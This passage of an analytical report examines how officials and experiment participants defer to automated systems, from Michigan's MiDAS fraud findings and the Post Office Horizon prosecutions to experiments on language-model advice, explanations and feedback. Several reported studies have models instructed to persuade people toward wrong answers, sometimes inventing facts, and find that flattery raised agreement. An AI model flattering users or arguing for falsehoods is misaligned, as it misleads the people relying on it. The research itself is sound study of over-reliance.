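In many cases no official looked at the file. A state review later examined 22,427 of these automatic findings, out of about 53,600 fraud cases, and found that 93% were wrong, or about 20,900 false accusations (Associated Press, 2017). The error acceptance rate defined earlier was 100% by design, because the procedure had no step at which staff could reject an output. Only the claimants could stop the process, if they opened the message in time.

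Findings that staff handled were often overturned too. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers roughly 28,000 findings in which employees had some involvement. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of them and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%. In 72% of the reversals, the original finding had relied on averages of quarterly wage information. Averaging can make an honest claim look fraudulent, because someone who earned $6,000 in the first half of a quarter, lost the job and then claimed benefits appears to have earned about $460 a week throughout the quarter.

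The error rate was about half as high in cases with human involvement, but that involvement may not be the reason, because the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. The 47.5% figure also doesn't measure how many of the system's mistakes the staff caught, because the review covered only findings of fraud and left out accusations that staff looked at and dropped. Staff still let through thousands of false accusations, many of them caused by a flaw that a comparison with weekly pay records would have exposed.

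The agency stopped issuing automatic findings in August 2015. The Associated Press reported that the official who had run the agency moved to "special projects" in January 2017. People the agency had wrongly accused waited until 2024 for a $20 million settlement. The University of Michigan puts their number at about 40,000. The agency acknowledged roughly 20,000, from the automatic cases alone. An agency that collects the penalties and bears little of the harm has little reason to pay for checking, as in Gan and Gan's simulation.

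### The presumption that computers work

Agencies control their own procedures but not the rules of evidence. In criminal trials in England and Wales, courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless someone produces evidence that it was not.

Green (2023), in *Computer says guilty*, traces the presumption that computers work properly to an older common-law rule that courts presume mechanical instruments to have been in order at the relevant time. Parliament reversed the rule for computers in section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it had been operating properly at all material times, and that any faults had not affected the output.

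In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, consulted on returning to a presumption. The Post Office, which ran its own prosecutions, supported the change. Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage* quotes the Post Office's criminal law division calling section 69 "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint". A respectable argument for repeal was that a sound prosecution could fail merely because the evidence did not meet the technical requirements. The Law Commission recommended repeal in 1997, Parliament legislated in 1999, and according to the Law Gazette the change took effect in 2000.

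The Post Office introduced Horizon, accounting software that showed shortfalls in branch accounts when no money was missing. In the years just before Horizon, courts convicted an average of six subpostmasters or staff a year. Between 1999 and 2015, they reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting based on Horizon evidence.

Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* describes the threshold for challenging the presumption as low, and once a challenge succeeds, the prosecution has to prove to the criminal standard that the computer was reliable. But a subpostmaster who wanted to challenge Horizon needed evidence of a fault inside a system that the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, controlled. Infolaw's *The Post Office Horizon scandal* recounts that Seema Misra's lawyers made several requests for disclosure about the system. She went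 to prison. Infolaw also quotes the argument that each conviction appeared to confirm Horizon's reliability, which made the next defendant's case harder and meant that undetected errors counted as evidence that the system worked.

People can reasonably disagree about how much of this was due to the presumption. Many commentators put more weight on the Post Office's failure to disclose what it knew, and Infolaw accepts that they are partly right. Under section 69, the Post Office might simply have called a witness to say that Horizon was working, though the defence could at least have cross-examined that witness. There is also evidence that judges trusted computers independently of the presumption. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords about June Tooby, a postmistress who defended herself in a case involving Capture, the Post Office software that preceded Horizon. He said that when she told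 the judge why she thought the computer was wrong, the judge dismissed the idea out of hand.

The High Court found in December 2019 that Horizon was unreliable, and an Act of Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024, but courts still presume that computers work correctly. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) invited views on this presumption in January 2025. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69 through the Victims and Courts Bill, but she withdrew the amendment after the minister said that the government was still considering the responses (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Ministers of both main parties had resisted a change for several years before the debate, arguing that almost every criminal case relies on computer evidence to some extent, so reversing the burden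 would delay the courts.

By March 2026 the peers campaigning for reform expected new court rules that would leave the presumption in place, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 2 Lord Beamish contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* (2026). Baroness Kidron called this a "quick fix" and asked for a fuller review, partly because AI systems now hallucinate. The bill became law in May. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Minutes* (2026) for June record no discussion of computer evidence, but they do record the committee's view that its rules cannot determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption is also common law, so new rules could perhaps make prosecutors disclose more about their software but probably couldn't abolish the presumption. In September 2026 the ministry still listed the call for evidence as closed,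 with no outcome. The Starmer government, which launched it, had left office by then, and the presumption appears to remain in force.

### How much room is left

| System | Who could refuse the output | How often they did |
|---|---|---|
| Polish profiling | Job counsellors | Reportedly under 1% |
| VioGén | Police officers, by raising the score | About 5% |
| RisCanvi | Prison and justice professionals | Reportedly about 3% |
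| US risk scores | Judges | Often, with wide variation |
| MiDAS, automatic cases | No official | Never |
| Horizon | Criminal courts, given evidence of a fault | Rarely |

Sceptics argue that fluency can hardly increase deference, based on rows like the first three and the fifth, where a well-written answer could add about five points at most. VioGén's output was not persuasive as prose. Officers apparently kept its scores because doing so was quick and safe, and those reasons would apply equally to a language model.

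An override rate does not reveal the error acceptance rate, but it does set a limit on it. Officials cannot have corrected more wrong outputs than the total number they overrode, so if $r$ is the override rate, $e$ the share of outputs that are wrong and $a$ the error acceptance rate, then

$$a \ge 1-\frac{r}{e}$$

If a fifth of the outputs were wrong, Polish staff, with an override rate of 1%, let through at least 95% of the errors, and fluency could hardly have increased their deference. VioGén officers, with an override rate of 5%, let through 75% of the errors if every override corrected a mistake, and about 94% if only one in four did. If only 5% of VioGén's scores were wrong, officers could have caught anywhere from none to all of the errors. Outsiders did not know how often these scores were wrong, so the claim that deference was already as high as it could go is likely true for Poland,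 certain for MiDAS's automatic cases, and unproven for VioGén and RisCanvi.

The choice of cases also favours the ceiling argument. MiDAS and Horizon became famous because institutions deferred to them with disastrous results. An office whose staff routinely corrected a bad program's errors would have produced no court case or investigation. Planted-error experiments with civil servants avoid this problem.

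Where officials deferred completely, any gain in accuracy would have helped, as in the earlier models. A language model that made half as many mistakes as MiDAS's automatic process would have cut false accusations from 930 to 465 per thousand findings.

The ceiling argument is weakest for judges and other professionals with the authority to reject a tool's recommendation. Many of them resisted bare scores, so their deference has plenty of room to rise. If a judge thinks a risk tool neglects the seriousness of the charge, a score cannot address that objection, but a language model can write two paragraphs on it. The ceiling also applies only to tasks that crude software already did. MiDAS could flag a claimant but could not summarise her file for the appeal hearing, so somebody had to read it.

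## Experiments on fluency and perceived competence

Officials in Poland and Spain kept nearly all of the bare scores they received. No office there gave some of its staff the same output as a reasoned argument, so the records can't show how much an argument would have added to their deference. An experiment can measure this by giving one group the argument and another only the answer.

### A conversation or a one-line hint

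*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people respond to an adviser over several rounds. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge (such as whether, if shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, the Earth would be smoother than one) and rated their confidence in each answer. They then received advice on five of the questions and answered those again. The first four rounds gave the adviser a good or bad record, and the fifth tested how far participants would follow its advice.

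The third experiment, with 420 undergraduates, is probably the closest existing test of fluent output against bare output. For the last round, the researchers picked the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the adviser always backed the wrong answer. About half the students discussed the question by text message for up to five minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to persuade them. The others saw a single line from an "LLM Assistant" that gave the supposedly correct answer without reasons, much as crude software would.

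Students accepted the wrong answer 42% of the time after the conversation and 17% of the time after the hint. All of them had started with the right answer, and the researchers estimate that only about 3% would have switched by chance. These rates measure error acceptance unusually cleanly because they exclude people who would have made the same mistake alone.

Conversation increased students' acceptance of good advice even more than their acceptance of bad advice. In the early rounds, among students who received no feedback, an adviser that contradicted a wrong answer changed the student's mind in 81% of conversations but with only 25% of hints. When it contradicted a correct answer, it changed the student's mind in 48% of conversations and with 32% of hints. A conversation gives students an argument they can check for flaws, which a bare answer does not. In the terms of Guo and colleagues,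 conversation both raised reliance and reduced discrimination loss. Some of the gap might reflect growing trust in the better adviser, since the same adviser was always right or always wrong in these rounds, but its record made no difference to these students in the final round.

Listeners' ability to tell good arguments from bad ones depended on whether they already had a firm opinion. Pooling all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that when listeners were 90% sure of the answer a language model was arguing against, a model arguing for the truth had an advantage of about 17 percentage points over one arguing for a falsehood. At 50% confidence the advantage was about one point. People mostly consult an assistant about things they don't know, so officials' confidence will often be closer to 50%.

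A five-minute chat differs from a one-line hint in more than fluency. It is longer, it gives reasons, and the adviser can answer objections. *Eclipsing Expertise* (Essaied, Mellouli and Khoury, 2026) describes an experiment that would separate style from substance. Experts would read the same AI analysis, containing the same logical error, in more or less polished prose, and the researchers would measure who notices the error. The conference abstract reports no findings. Until there are some, the gap between 17% and 42% could come mainly from having an argument at all, however plainly worded.

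Jones and colleagues used a language model to label each adviser's tactics in 3,563 conversations, which gives a hint about the effect of style. A language model that flattered the participant in its first message had about 2.5 times the odds of winning agreement, while using mathematics or general principles made no clear difference. The researchers did not assign tactics at random, so part of the difference may be that models flattered people who were easier to persuade anyway. Developers can also change how often a model flatters people. On the same questions, GPT-5 did so in 8% of conversations and GPT-4.5 in 40%.

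Students gave in to a bare hint 17% of the time, while Spanish police officers kept 95% of VioGén's bare scores. The two figures measure different things, since many of the police scores were presumably right. Still, the students had their own answers, had no supervisor and lost nothing by ignoring the hint. The experiment therefore supports the worry about fluency best for people like the American judges, and is little evidence about the Polish job counsellors.

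### What a bad record changes

In the third experiment, half the students learned the correct answer after each round, and the adviser's record strongly affected them. When the adviser had been right four times in a row, 67% of these students abandoned a correct final answer on its advice, compared with 21% when it had been wrong four times. Among students who received no feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The one-line hints followed the same pattern at lower rates, with 25% and 6% for students who had feedback and 19% and 16% for those who didn't.

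The first two experiments tested people on the question they felt least sure about. With feedback, students sided with an adviser that had just made four consecutive errors 61% of the time, even though they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. Without feedback, they sided with it 89% of the time and with a perfect adviser 90% of the time. Their frequent agreement with an adviser they rated poorly illustrates why Ibrahim and colleagues separate trust from reliance.

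Without feedback, people accepted errors at much the same rate however often the adviser was wrong. If officials behave like that, a better model cannot make them more credulous, and uncaught errors fall in proportion to its error rate. But feedback made deference depend on the adviser's competence, and it raised acceptance of the good adviser's first mistake from 38% to 67%.

Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so a student who gave up a firm belief for an adviser that had been right four times out of four was following a sensible policy. By the strategy-graded standard, much of that deference was earned. Deference to the adviser that had been wrong four times was unearned, although students who received no feedback had little means of knowing its record.

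Most earlier research could not have detected this. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 studies in a large review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which had found that people working with AI perform worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. Only 10 of the 74 studies told participants the correct answers during the task. Those 10 reported somewhat better results for people working with AI, but the evidence is tentative, and none of the 74 assigned feedback at random, whereas Jones and colleagues did.

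Public offices often resemble the condition without feedback, because a wrongly refused claimant who doesn't appeal looks the same in the files as a rightly refused one. Qi and Wang supposed that people could go on misjudging an AI for a long time, and in this experiment people without feedback didn't adjust even to an adviser that was never right.

### Language models against human advisers

For their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited American adults online, with an average age of 37, and paired some with GPT-5 and others with a fellow participant. The researchers assigned each adviser an answer to argue for, and everyone received feedback. Across all rounds, people ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with the human adviser 65% of the time. GPT-5 was already ahead in the first round, when it won 83% of disagreements and human advisers won 50%.

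When the adviser was wrong in the last round, the model still prevailed 63% of the time and the human 33%. A good record also helped the model more. The model prevailed in 90% of final disagreements after four correct answers and 55% after two right and two wrong, compared with 51% and 45% for human advisers.

The human advisers were strangers with no special knowledge, though, and on nearly half of the questions they were arguing against the answer they had given. Their typical message was 56 characters long, compared with 237 for the model. An official who wants a second opinion would ask an experienced colleague or a lawyer, and the experiment did not compare the model with either.

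A bigger reservation about all four experiments is that the researchers told the models to win and allowed them to invent facts. An assistant in a benefits office makes mistakes without trying to defend them, and it may back down when someone objects. Even when told to persuade, the language models in the first three experiments sometimes conceded when they were arguing for a falsehood. The participants in those experiments were students at one American university, and nobody in any of the experiments earned more for being right. The advice did not come from an institution either, so participants had no procedure to follow and no claimant to harm. People might be more careful or less careful in an office. Participants who rated themselves experienced in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade in those fields, which suggests that knowledge alone will not protect officials.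 People who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade.

### When people choose whether to ask

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) let people choose whether to consult the adviser, whereas Jones and colleagues made everyone listen to it. In three experiments with 1,372 participants, Shaw and Nave set seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and gave most people a chat window containing GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. Hidden instructions made the model return either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

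In the first experiment, people working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the assistant solved 71.0% when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. Having the assistant raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Those who opened the chat followed the correct answer 92.7% of the time and the faulty one 79.8% of the time. Across all three experiments, the share following faulty answers was 73.2%.

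Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", but neither percentage simply measures how often people accepted the assistant's errors. In the first experiment, people opened the chat on only 53% of the puzzles for which the assistant was faulty, so about 42% of its potential errors ended up as someone's answer. Many people would have given the faulty answer anyway, since more than half got the puzzles wrong on their own. The fall in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. It was 14 points overall, or roughly 27 points on the puzzles where people opened the chat, assuming they would otherwise have done as well as the group working alone.

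In another experiment, the advice did no measurable harm. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared people who saw a model's two leading answers to 122 questions on which the model was unsure with people who saw no answers. Those who saw the answers were 17.4 points more accurate where the model was right and no less accurate where it was wrong. They adopted the wrong answers more often than not, so they were probably replacing their own mistakes with the model's.

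In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They solved fewer puzzles than participants with unlimited time, but those who consulted the assistant followed its faulty answers about as often (72% versus 75%). Haste alone may therefore explain less of officials' deference than one would expect, at least for questions short enough to answer in half a minute.

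In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the faulty answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed correct answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%). The treatment improved their judgement, but they still accepted more than half of the faulty answers. Shaw and Nave combined payment and feedback, so the experiment can't show which caused the improvement. The assistant was also wrong half the time, and the contracting paradox implies that the same payment would lead to much less checking of a system that errs once in a hundred answers.

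### Recruiters with a better tool

Only one of these experiments varied how good the AI was and used people doing their normal work. Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters at their usual hourly rates, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each judged whether 44 job applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that includes a mathematics test, so he knew the right answer for every applicant. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work alone or with a tool that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always, and told those with the tool how accurate it was. They practised on 12 applications with feedback, and he then measured their work on the other 32 without feedback.

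The table shows the results after he dropped 19 recruiters who had failed an attention check.

| Tool | How often recruiters followed it | Time per application | Recruiters' correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| Right 75% of the time | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| Right 85% of the time | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Always right | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Dell'Acqua concludes that the better of the two imperfect tools made recruiters lazier and less accurate. The evidence on effort is fairly strong. Recruiters with the 85% tool followed it more often and spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75% tool. However, they spent about as long as recruiters with no tool, so it would be more accurate to say that the weaker tool increased effort than that the better one reduced it. His other measure of effort, the number of times recruiters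 clicked to open parts of an application, did not differ reliably.

The evidence on accuracy is weak. The two groups' rates of correct decisions differed by one point, a gap that would often arise by chance (p = 0.52). The group with the weaker tool did better on a ten-point score that also counts the recruiter's confidence, but the difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). Dell'Acqua preregistered both measures. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, suspects that the accuracy gap would not replicate, though he is more optimistic about the results for time and effort. He also notes that the descriptions of the tools differed in wording as well as in percentages, with one performing "very well" and the other "well". Nobody appears to have published a replication.

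The 85% accurate tool made 40% fewer mistakes than the 75% accurate one, but the recruiters who used it did not make better decisions. Excessive deference cannot be the main reason, because recruiters who simply copied the 85% tool would have been right 85% of the time. They were right 74% of the time, so they must have rejected a good deal of correct advice. As Collins says, the simplest way to raise accuracy would have been to remove the recruiters. Dell'Acqua told the recruiters with the perfect tool that it was right more than 99% of the time, and they still went against it on about 15% of applications.

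### Aversion and appreciation

The recruiters who overruled a near-infallible tool showed algorithm aversion. The opposite, algorithm appreciation, is giving advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm. Both are well documented, and which one appears seems to depend on the task and the person's experience of the machine. Shaw and Nave summarise the two classic findings. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people often stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026) adds that they do so even after small errors and even when the human forecasters they turn to are worse. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people prefer algorithmic judgement to human judgement in structured tasks with objective answers.

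People seem to start out appreciating advice from language models. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, 94% of the people who had chatted with GPT-5 correctly judged it to be an AI, and they had agreed with it from the first round, before it had any record. The instructions had even warned them that the adviser might not always be correct. The public reputation of language models for making things up, which gives sceptics some of their hope, did little to protect these participants. Agreement fell only when people saw the adviser's mistakes, as the research on aversion would predict, and even then it fell less than the adviser's record warranted.

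Experience seems to make people more averse to a tool's advice. Dell'Acqua's more experienced recruiters gained less from the perfect tool than the others (11 points of accuracy against 17) because they were more inclined to rely on their own judgement. They seem to have gained more from the 75% tool, which left more errors for them to correct. If this carries over to the public sector, the caseworkers best able to catch a model's errors will also reject the most good advice.

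Another cause is embarrassment. In the experiment behind *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers received recommendations from an AI that was right 85% of the time, more often than any of them was alone. All of them improved, but they improved less when others could see how much they relied on it. This visibility stopped a quarter of the workers who would otherwise have beaten the AI's accuracy with its help from doing so. In a related experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), concern about how they came across led participants to follow the AI 4.5 percentage points less often. Their accuracy fell by 2.7 points because they replaced advice they knew to be 85% accurate with their own answers, which were right about 25% of the time.

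Being watched does not always have this effect. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* cites a 2000 study by Skitka and colleagues in which people explicitly accountable for accuracy checked more and made fewer errors of omission and commission. The effect may depend largely on what the observer can see. Staff have a reason to check the machine if their supervisor sees only whether decisions turn out right, but a reason to look independent if the supervisor sees how often they use it. In an office where departing from the official score requires a written justification, they have a reason to follow the score.

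Following an AI nearly all the time can also be sensible. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions with the help of AI systems, and only 7.7% of their final answers differed from both AI responses. That override rate resembles the Spanish police's, but the teams were right 81.7% of the time. The people alone were right on slightly more than a third of the questions, and picking the best AI on each question would have produced right answers on about three quarters.

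Dell'Acqua's formal model implies that underrating a machine never harms decisions and sometimes improves them, because people who underrate it check its work when better-informed people would not. But the model assumes that anyone who checks always finds the right answer, and the recruiters he studied were right 72% of the time when working without a tool.

### Working without the AI afterwards

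The models of fading skill in the earlier section assumed that people get worse at a task when a machine does it for them. The colonoscopy study suggests that they do, but it was observational, and so was a 2020 study by Dahmani and Bohbot, which *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* describes. Dahmani and Bohbot found that people who had used satellite navigation more over their lives had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. People with a poor sense of direction may use satellite navigation more, although the pattern held when the researchers tested people again years later. Satellite navigation also gives instructions without arguing for them, so if it does weaken memory, people can lose skill to a machine that isn't fluent.

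A randomised experiment can rule out the explanation that weaker people are more likely to choose the tool. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, about half had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already supplied with the problem and its solution, so they could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and asked everyone to solve the last three alone. On these, the people who had used the assistant did worse and were less persistent than the control group.

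Twelve problems are too few for anyone to forget how fractions work. Participants more likely put in less effort, since they suddenly had to work out answers they had previously been given, while the control group had been practising all along. That kind of loss might disappear after a night's sleep or a few problems done by hand, whereas the doctors in the colonoscopy study worked with AI for months. The assistant was also always right, and the researchers did not compare it with a less reliable one, so the experiment can't test the prediction by Singh and colleagues that people lose skill faster when the system is better.

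Even a temporary loss of persistence matters for checking, though. An official who accepts eleven sound memos in a row and then has to work through the twelfth using the original documents is in much the same position as the participants when the sidebar vanished, except that she sees no sign on the screen that the help is no longer good.

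## Experiments on explanations

An official who receives reasons along with an answer can use them to look for mistakes, or she can take them as a sign that the answer is sound and check it less. Before language models were in general use, researchers had begun studying which of these happens, because developers hoped that programs would be easier to supervise if they explained their predictions.

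In many early studies, people did better with an AI that explained itself than they did alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was far more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it raised their scores. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI 75%, and the AI alone 87%.

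They therefore chose three tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as the people. In two of them, participants judged whether a beer or book review was positive or negative. The AI was right 84% of the time, and people working alone scored in the mid-80s in pilot tests. The third task used logic questions from the American law school admission test, on which the AI scored 65% and people 67%. Everyone who worked with the AI saw its recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the most influential words. For the logic questions, it was an argument of one or two sentences written by a person. These arguments had the same style whether the recommended answer was right or wrong.

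Explanations did not significantly raise accuracy on any task. On beer reviews, accuracy was 89% without explanations and 88% with them. On beer reviews and logic questions, people given explanations did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On book reviews, by contrast, explanations raised accuracy by about five points when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could spot those mistakes unaided and learned to trust the AI less.

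### The effort of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, replied that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. In the earlier experiments, following an explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so the explanations didn't make mistakes easier to find. To judge an argument about a passage, for example, you have to read the passage.

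In one study, participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested one. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the route to it highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the highlighting could see the mistake. In the two smaller sizes of maze, highlights made no reliable difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest, with 50 squares on each side, people with highlights accepted wrong exits less often.

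Another 170 people received the route as a written list of directions ("left, up, right" and so on). The list contained the same mistake, but they had to trace the route step by step to find it. They accepted wrong exits about as often as people who had no explanation.

In a small follow-up, 15 people saw the highlighting turn blue wherever the route had crossed a wall, and none accepted a wrong exit. However, a program that could detect its own illegal move could also have avoided it. In an office, such a warning would have to come from a separate check, such as searching a legal database to see whether a cited case exists.

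People also accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. They were willing to give up part of their pay to get an explanation, and they gave up about 19 percentage points more for highlights than for written directions.

This account can be put in symbols. Let $c$ be the effort of checking an answer with the help of its explanation, $d$ the effort of doing the task from scratch, $p$ the chance that the answer is wrong, and $B$ what the person gains by getting it right. As in the contracting model, checking is worthwhile only if it costs less than $pB$, so an explanation turns acceptance into checking when

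$$c < pB < d$$

In the small mazes, $d$ was low, so people could solve them without help and the highlights exposed few extra errors. With written directions, $c$ was too high. Only the highlights on the largest mazes had both a high enough $d$ and a low enough $c$.

### When nothing on the page settles the question

The mazes suited explanations unusually well, because each had one right answer and a wrong route visibly broke a rule. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) used a task without those advantages. In it, 200 people read short biographies and picked each person's profession from a list of five, including professor, physician and surgeon. An AI suggested an answer, and for about half the participants it also highlighted the words that counted for and against that answer. The researchers measured how hard each biography was by how much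 people without AI disagreed about it.

On easy biographies, people shown highlights accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes. The benefit shrank as the biographies got harder and vanished for the hardest, where the highlights may have been harmful. The evidence for this pattern is modest, since it was statistically significant for agreement with the AI (p = 0.039) but not for accuracy (p = 0.118).

Highlights helped only with hard cases in the maze experiment but only with easy ones here. The results differ because the cases were hard for different reasons. A large maze takes a long time to solve, but a person can reject a bad route at a glance, so $d$ is high and $c$ is low. If a biography describes someone who teaches medicine and also sees patients, no highlighted word can show that "professor" is wrong.

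Officials face both kinds of difficulty. Working out an overpayment from three years of payslips is like solving a large maze, while deciding whether an illness prevents someone from working is like interpreting an ambiguous biography. *In Search of Verifiability* argues that in most tasks an answer can't easily be checked, whatever method is used to explain it.

Explanations may still help people recognise the limits of their own knowledge. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) cites work by von Zahn and colleagues in which explanations improved people's judgement of what they knew and their choices about what to delegate. According to Koch, this happens when an explanation makes it easy to see how the model's reasoning differs from the person's. An official who sees the model's answer before thinking about the case has no reasoning of her own to compare.

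### Explanations and links from language models

Language models usually justify an answer with a paragraph of prose, sometimes followed by links. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations and links separately. The study gave 308 American adults eight yes-or-no factual questions each, with a response from a fictional assistant that was wrong half the time. Responses came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to real, relevant web pages. Participants never learned whether they had been right. The last column of the table averages the cases where the assistant was right and where it was wrong.

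| What people saw | Agreed with a right answer | Agreed with a wrong answer | Their own answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | 45% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% |
| Answer and links | 73% | 68% | 53% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 80% | 77% | 52% |

Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong ones by 5, while links raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. The 5-point rise is much smaller than the 25-point gap between a conversation and a one-line hint in the experiment by Jones and colleagues. But the explanations experiment used questions that most people in a pilot test had got wrong, so many participants probably already believed the wrong answer, leaving little room for agreement with it to rise.

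Explanations had a larger effect on what people thought of the responses. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the justification at 5.5 whether the explained answer was right or wrong, compared with less than 3 for a bare answer. An explanation also cut the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer from 65% to 28%, and in an office that question might be the only check on the answer.

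Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. The effort account doesn't easily explain the 70%, because checking those two figures takes a few seconds. Perhaps people don't know how quick a check will be until they start it, and a paragraph that reads well gives them little reason to start.

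Also, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the assistant was wrong, people who clicked on a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click and about 20% for those with no links. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with, and they still answered wrong most of the time.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) uses this experiment to distinguish features that make an answer easier to verify from features that make it look more authoritative. The first kind can lower $c$ in the notation above. The second can lower the reader's estimate of $p$, which makes checking seem less worthwhile. Links do both. Participants were more confident in their answers when links were present, including when the assistant was wrong.

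### Length and stated doubt

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of explanations on belief. The study asked 301 people to estimate, from the explanation alone, how likely a language model's answer was to be right. Some responses gave only an answer and the model's confidence in it, in about nine words. Others added a short or long justification, and the long ones were typically 60 to 120 words.

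People thought answers with longer explanations were more likely to be right, but length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability by the chance that a person rated a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. People scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with the nine-word statements, a difference that could be due to chance. The probabilities that the models computed internally for their own answers scored between 75% and 78%. The models therefore had useful information about which answers were doubtful, but most of it was missing from their ordinary prose.

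The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the researchers' remedy does not depend on the model. They matched the wording of each answer to the model's internal probability, so that a doubtful answer began with a phrase such as "I am not sure". In their analysis, participants then estimated the models' accuracy better. The participants' own answers were no more accurate, because most participants didn't know the subject. When they rejected a model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. An agency could make better use of the warning by sending doubtful cases to a specialist.

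*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a trial in which 400 people received AI advice with a standing disclaimer, with uncertain words highlighted, or with the answer only implied. Each method reduced acceptance of wrong advice in at least some settings, but the methods generally didn't help people judge when to rely on the AI. Some participants became more confident after relying on it badly.

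### Explanations that argue both sides

Many current models work through a problem in text before answering, and users may see that reasoning or a summary of it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether seeing this reasoning helps people who cannot check the answer themselves. They showed high-school graduates answers to problems from India's engineering entrance exam that most of them could not solve. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong. One group of 25 saw only the answers, and four other groups of 25 each saw a different kind of explanation as well.

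The accuracy figures imply that people accepted about 53% of the wrong answers when they saw only the answer, 55% when they saw the model's full reasoning, and 58% when they saw an explanation written afterwards to defend the answer. They accepted about 47% when the explanation argued both for and against the answer.

With only about 100 wrong answers per group, these gaps could easily be chance. Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, but their results are more favorable to those explanations than that. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers from 61% to 76%, a much larger increase than for wrong answers. People who saw both sides accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones, so they were no more accurate overall (60%) than people who saw the full reasoning. An agency might prefer the two-sided version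 if acting on a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

The 2021 experiments had a similar result. When their AI was unsure, Bansal and colleagues sometimes also showed participants the case for its second choice. Participants then agreed with the AI less often, but they were no more accurate, because they still had to find the right answer themselves.

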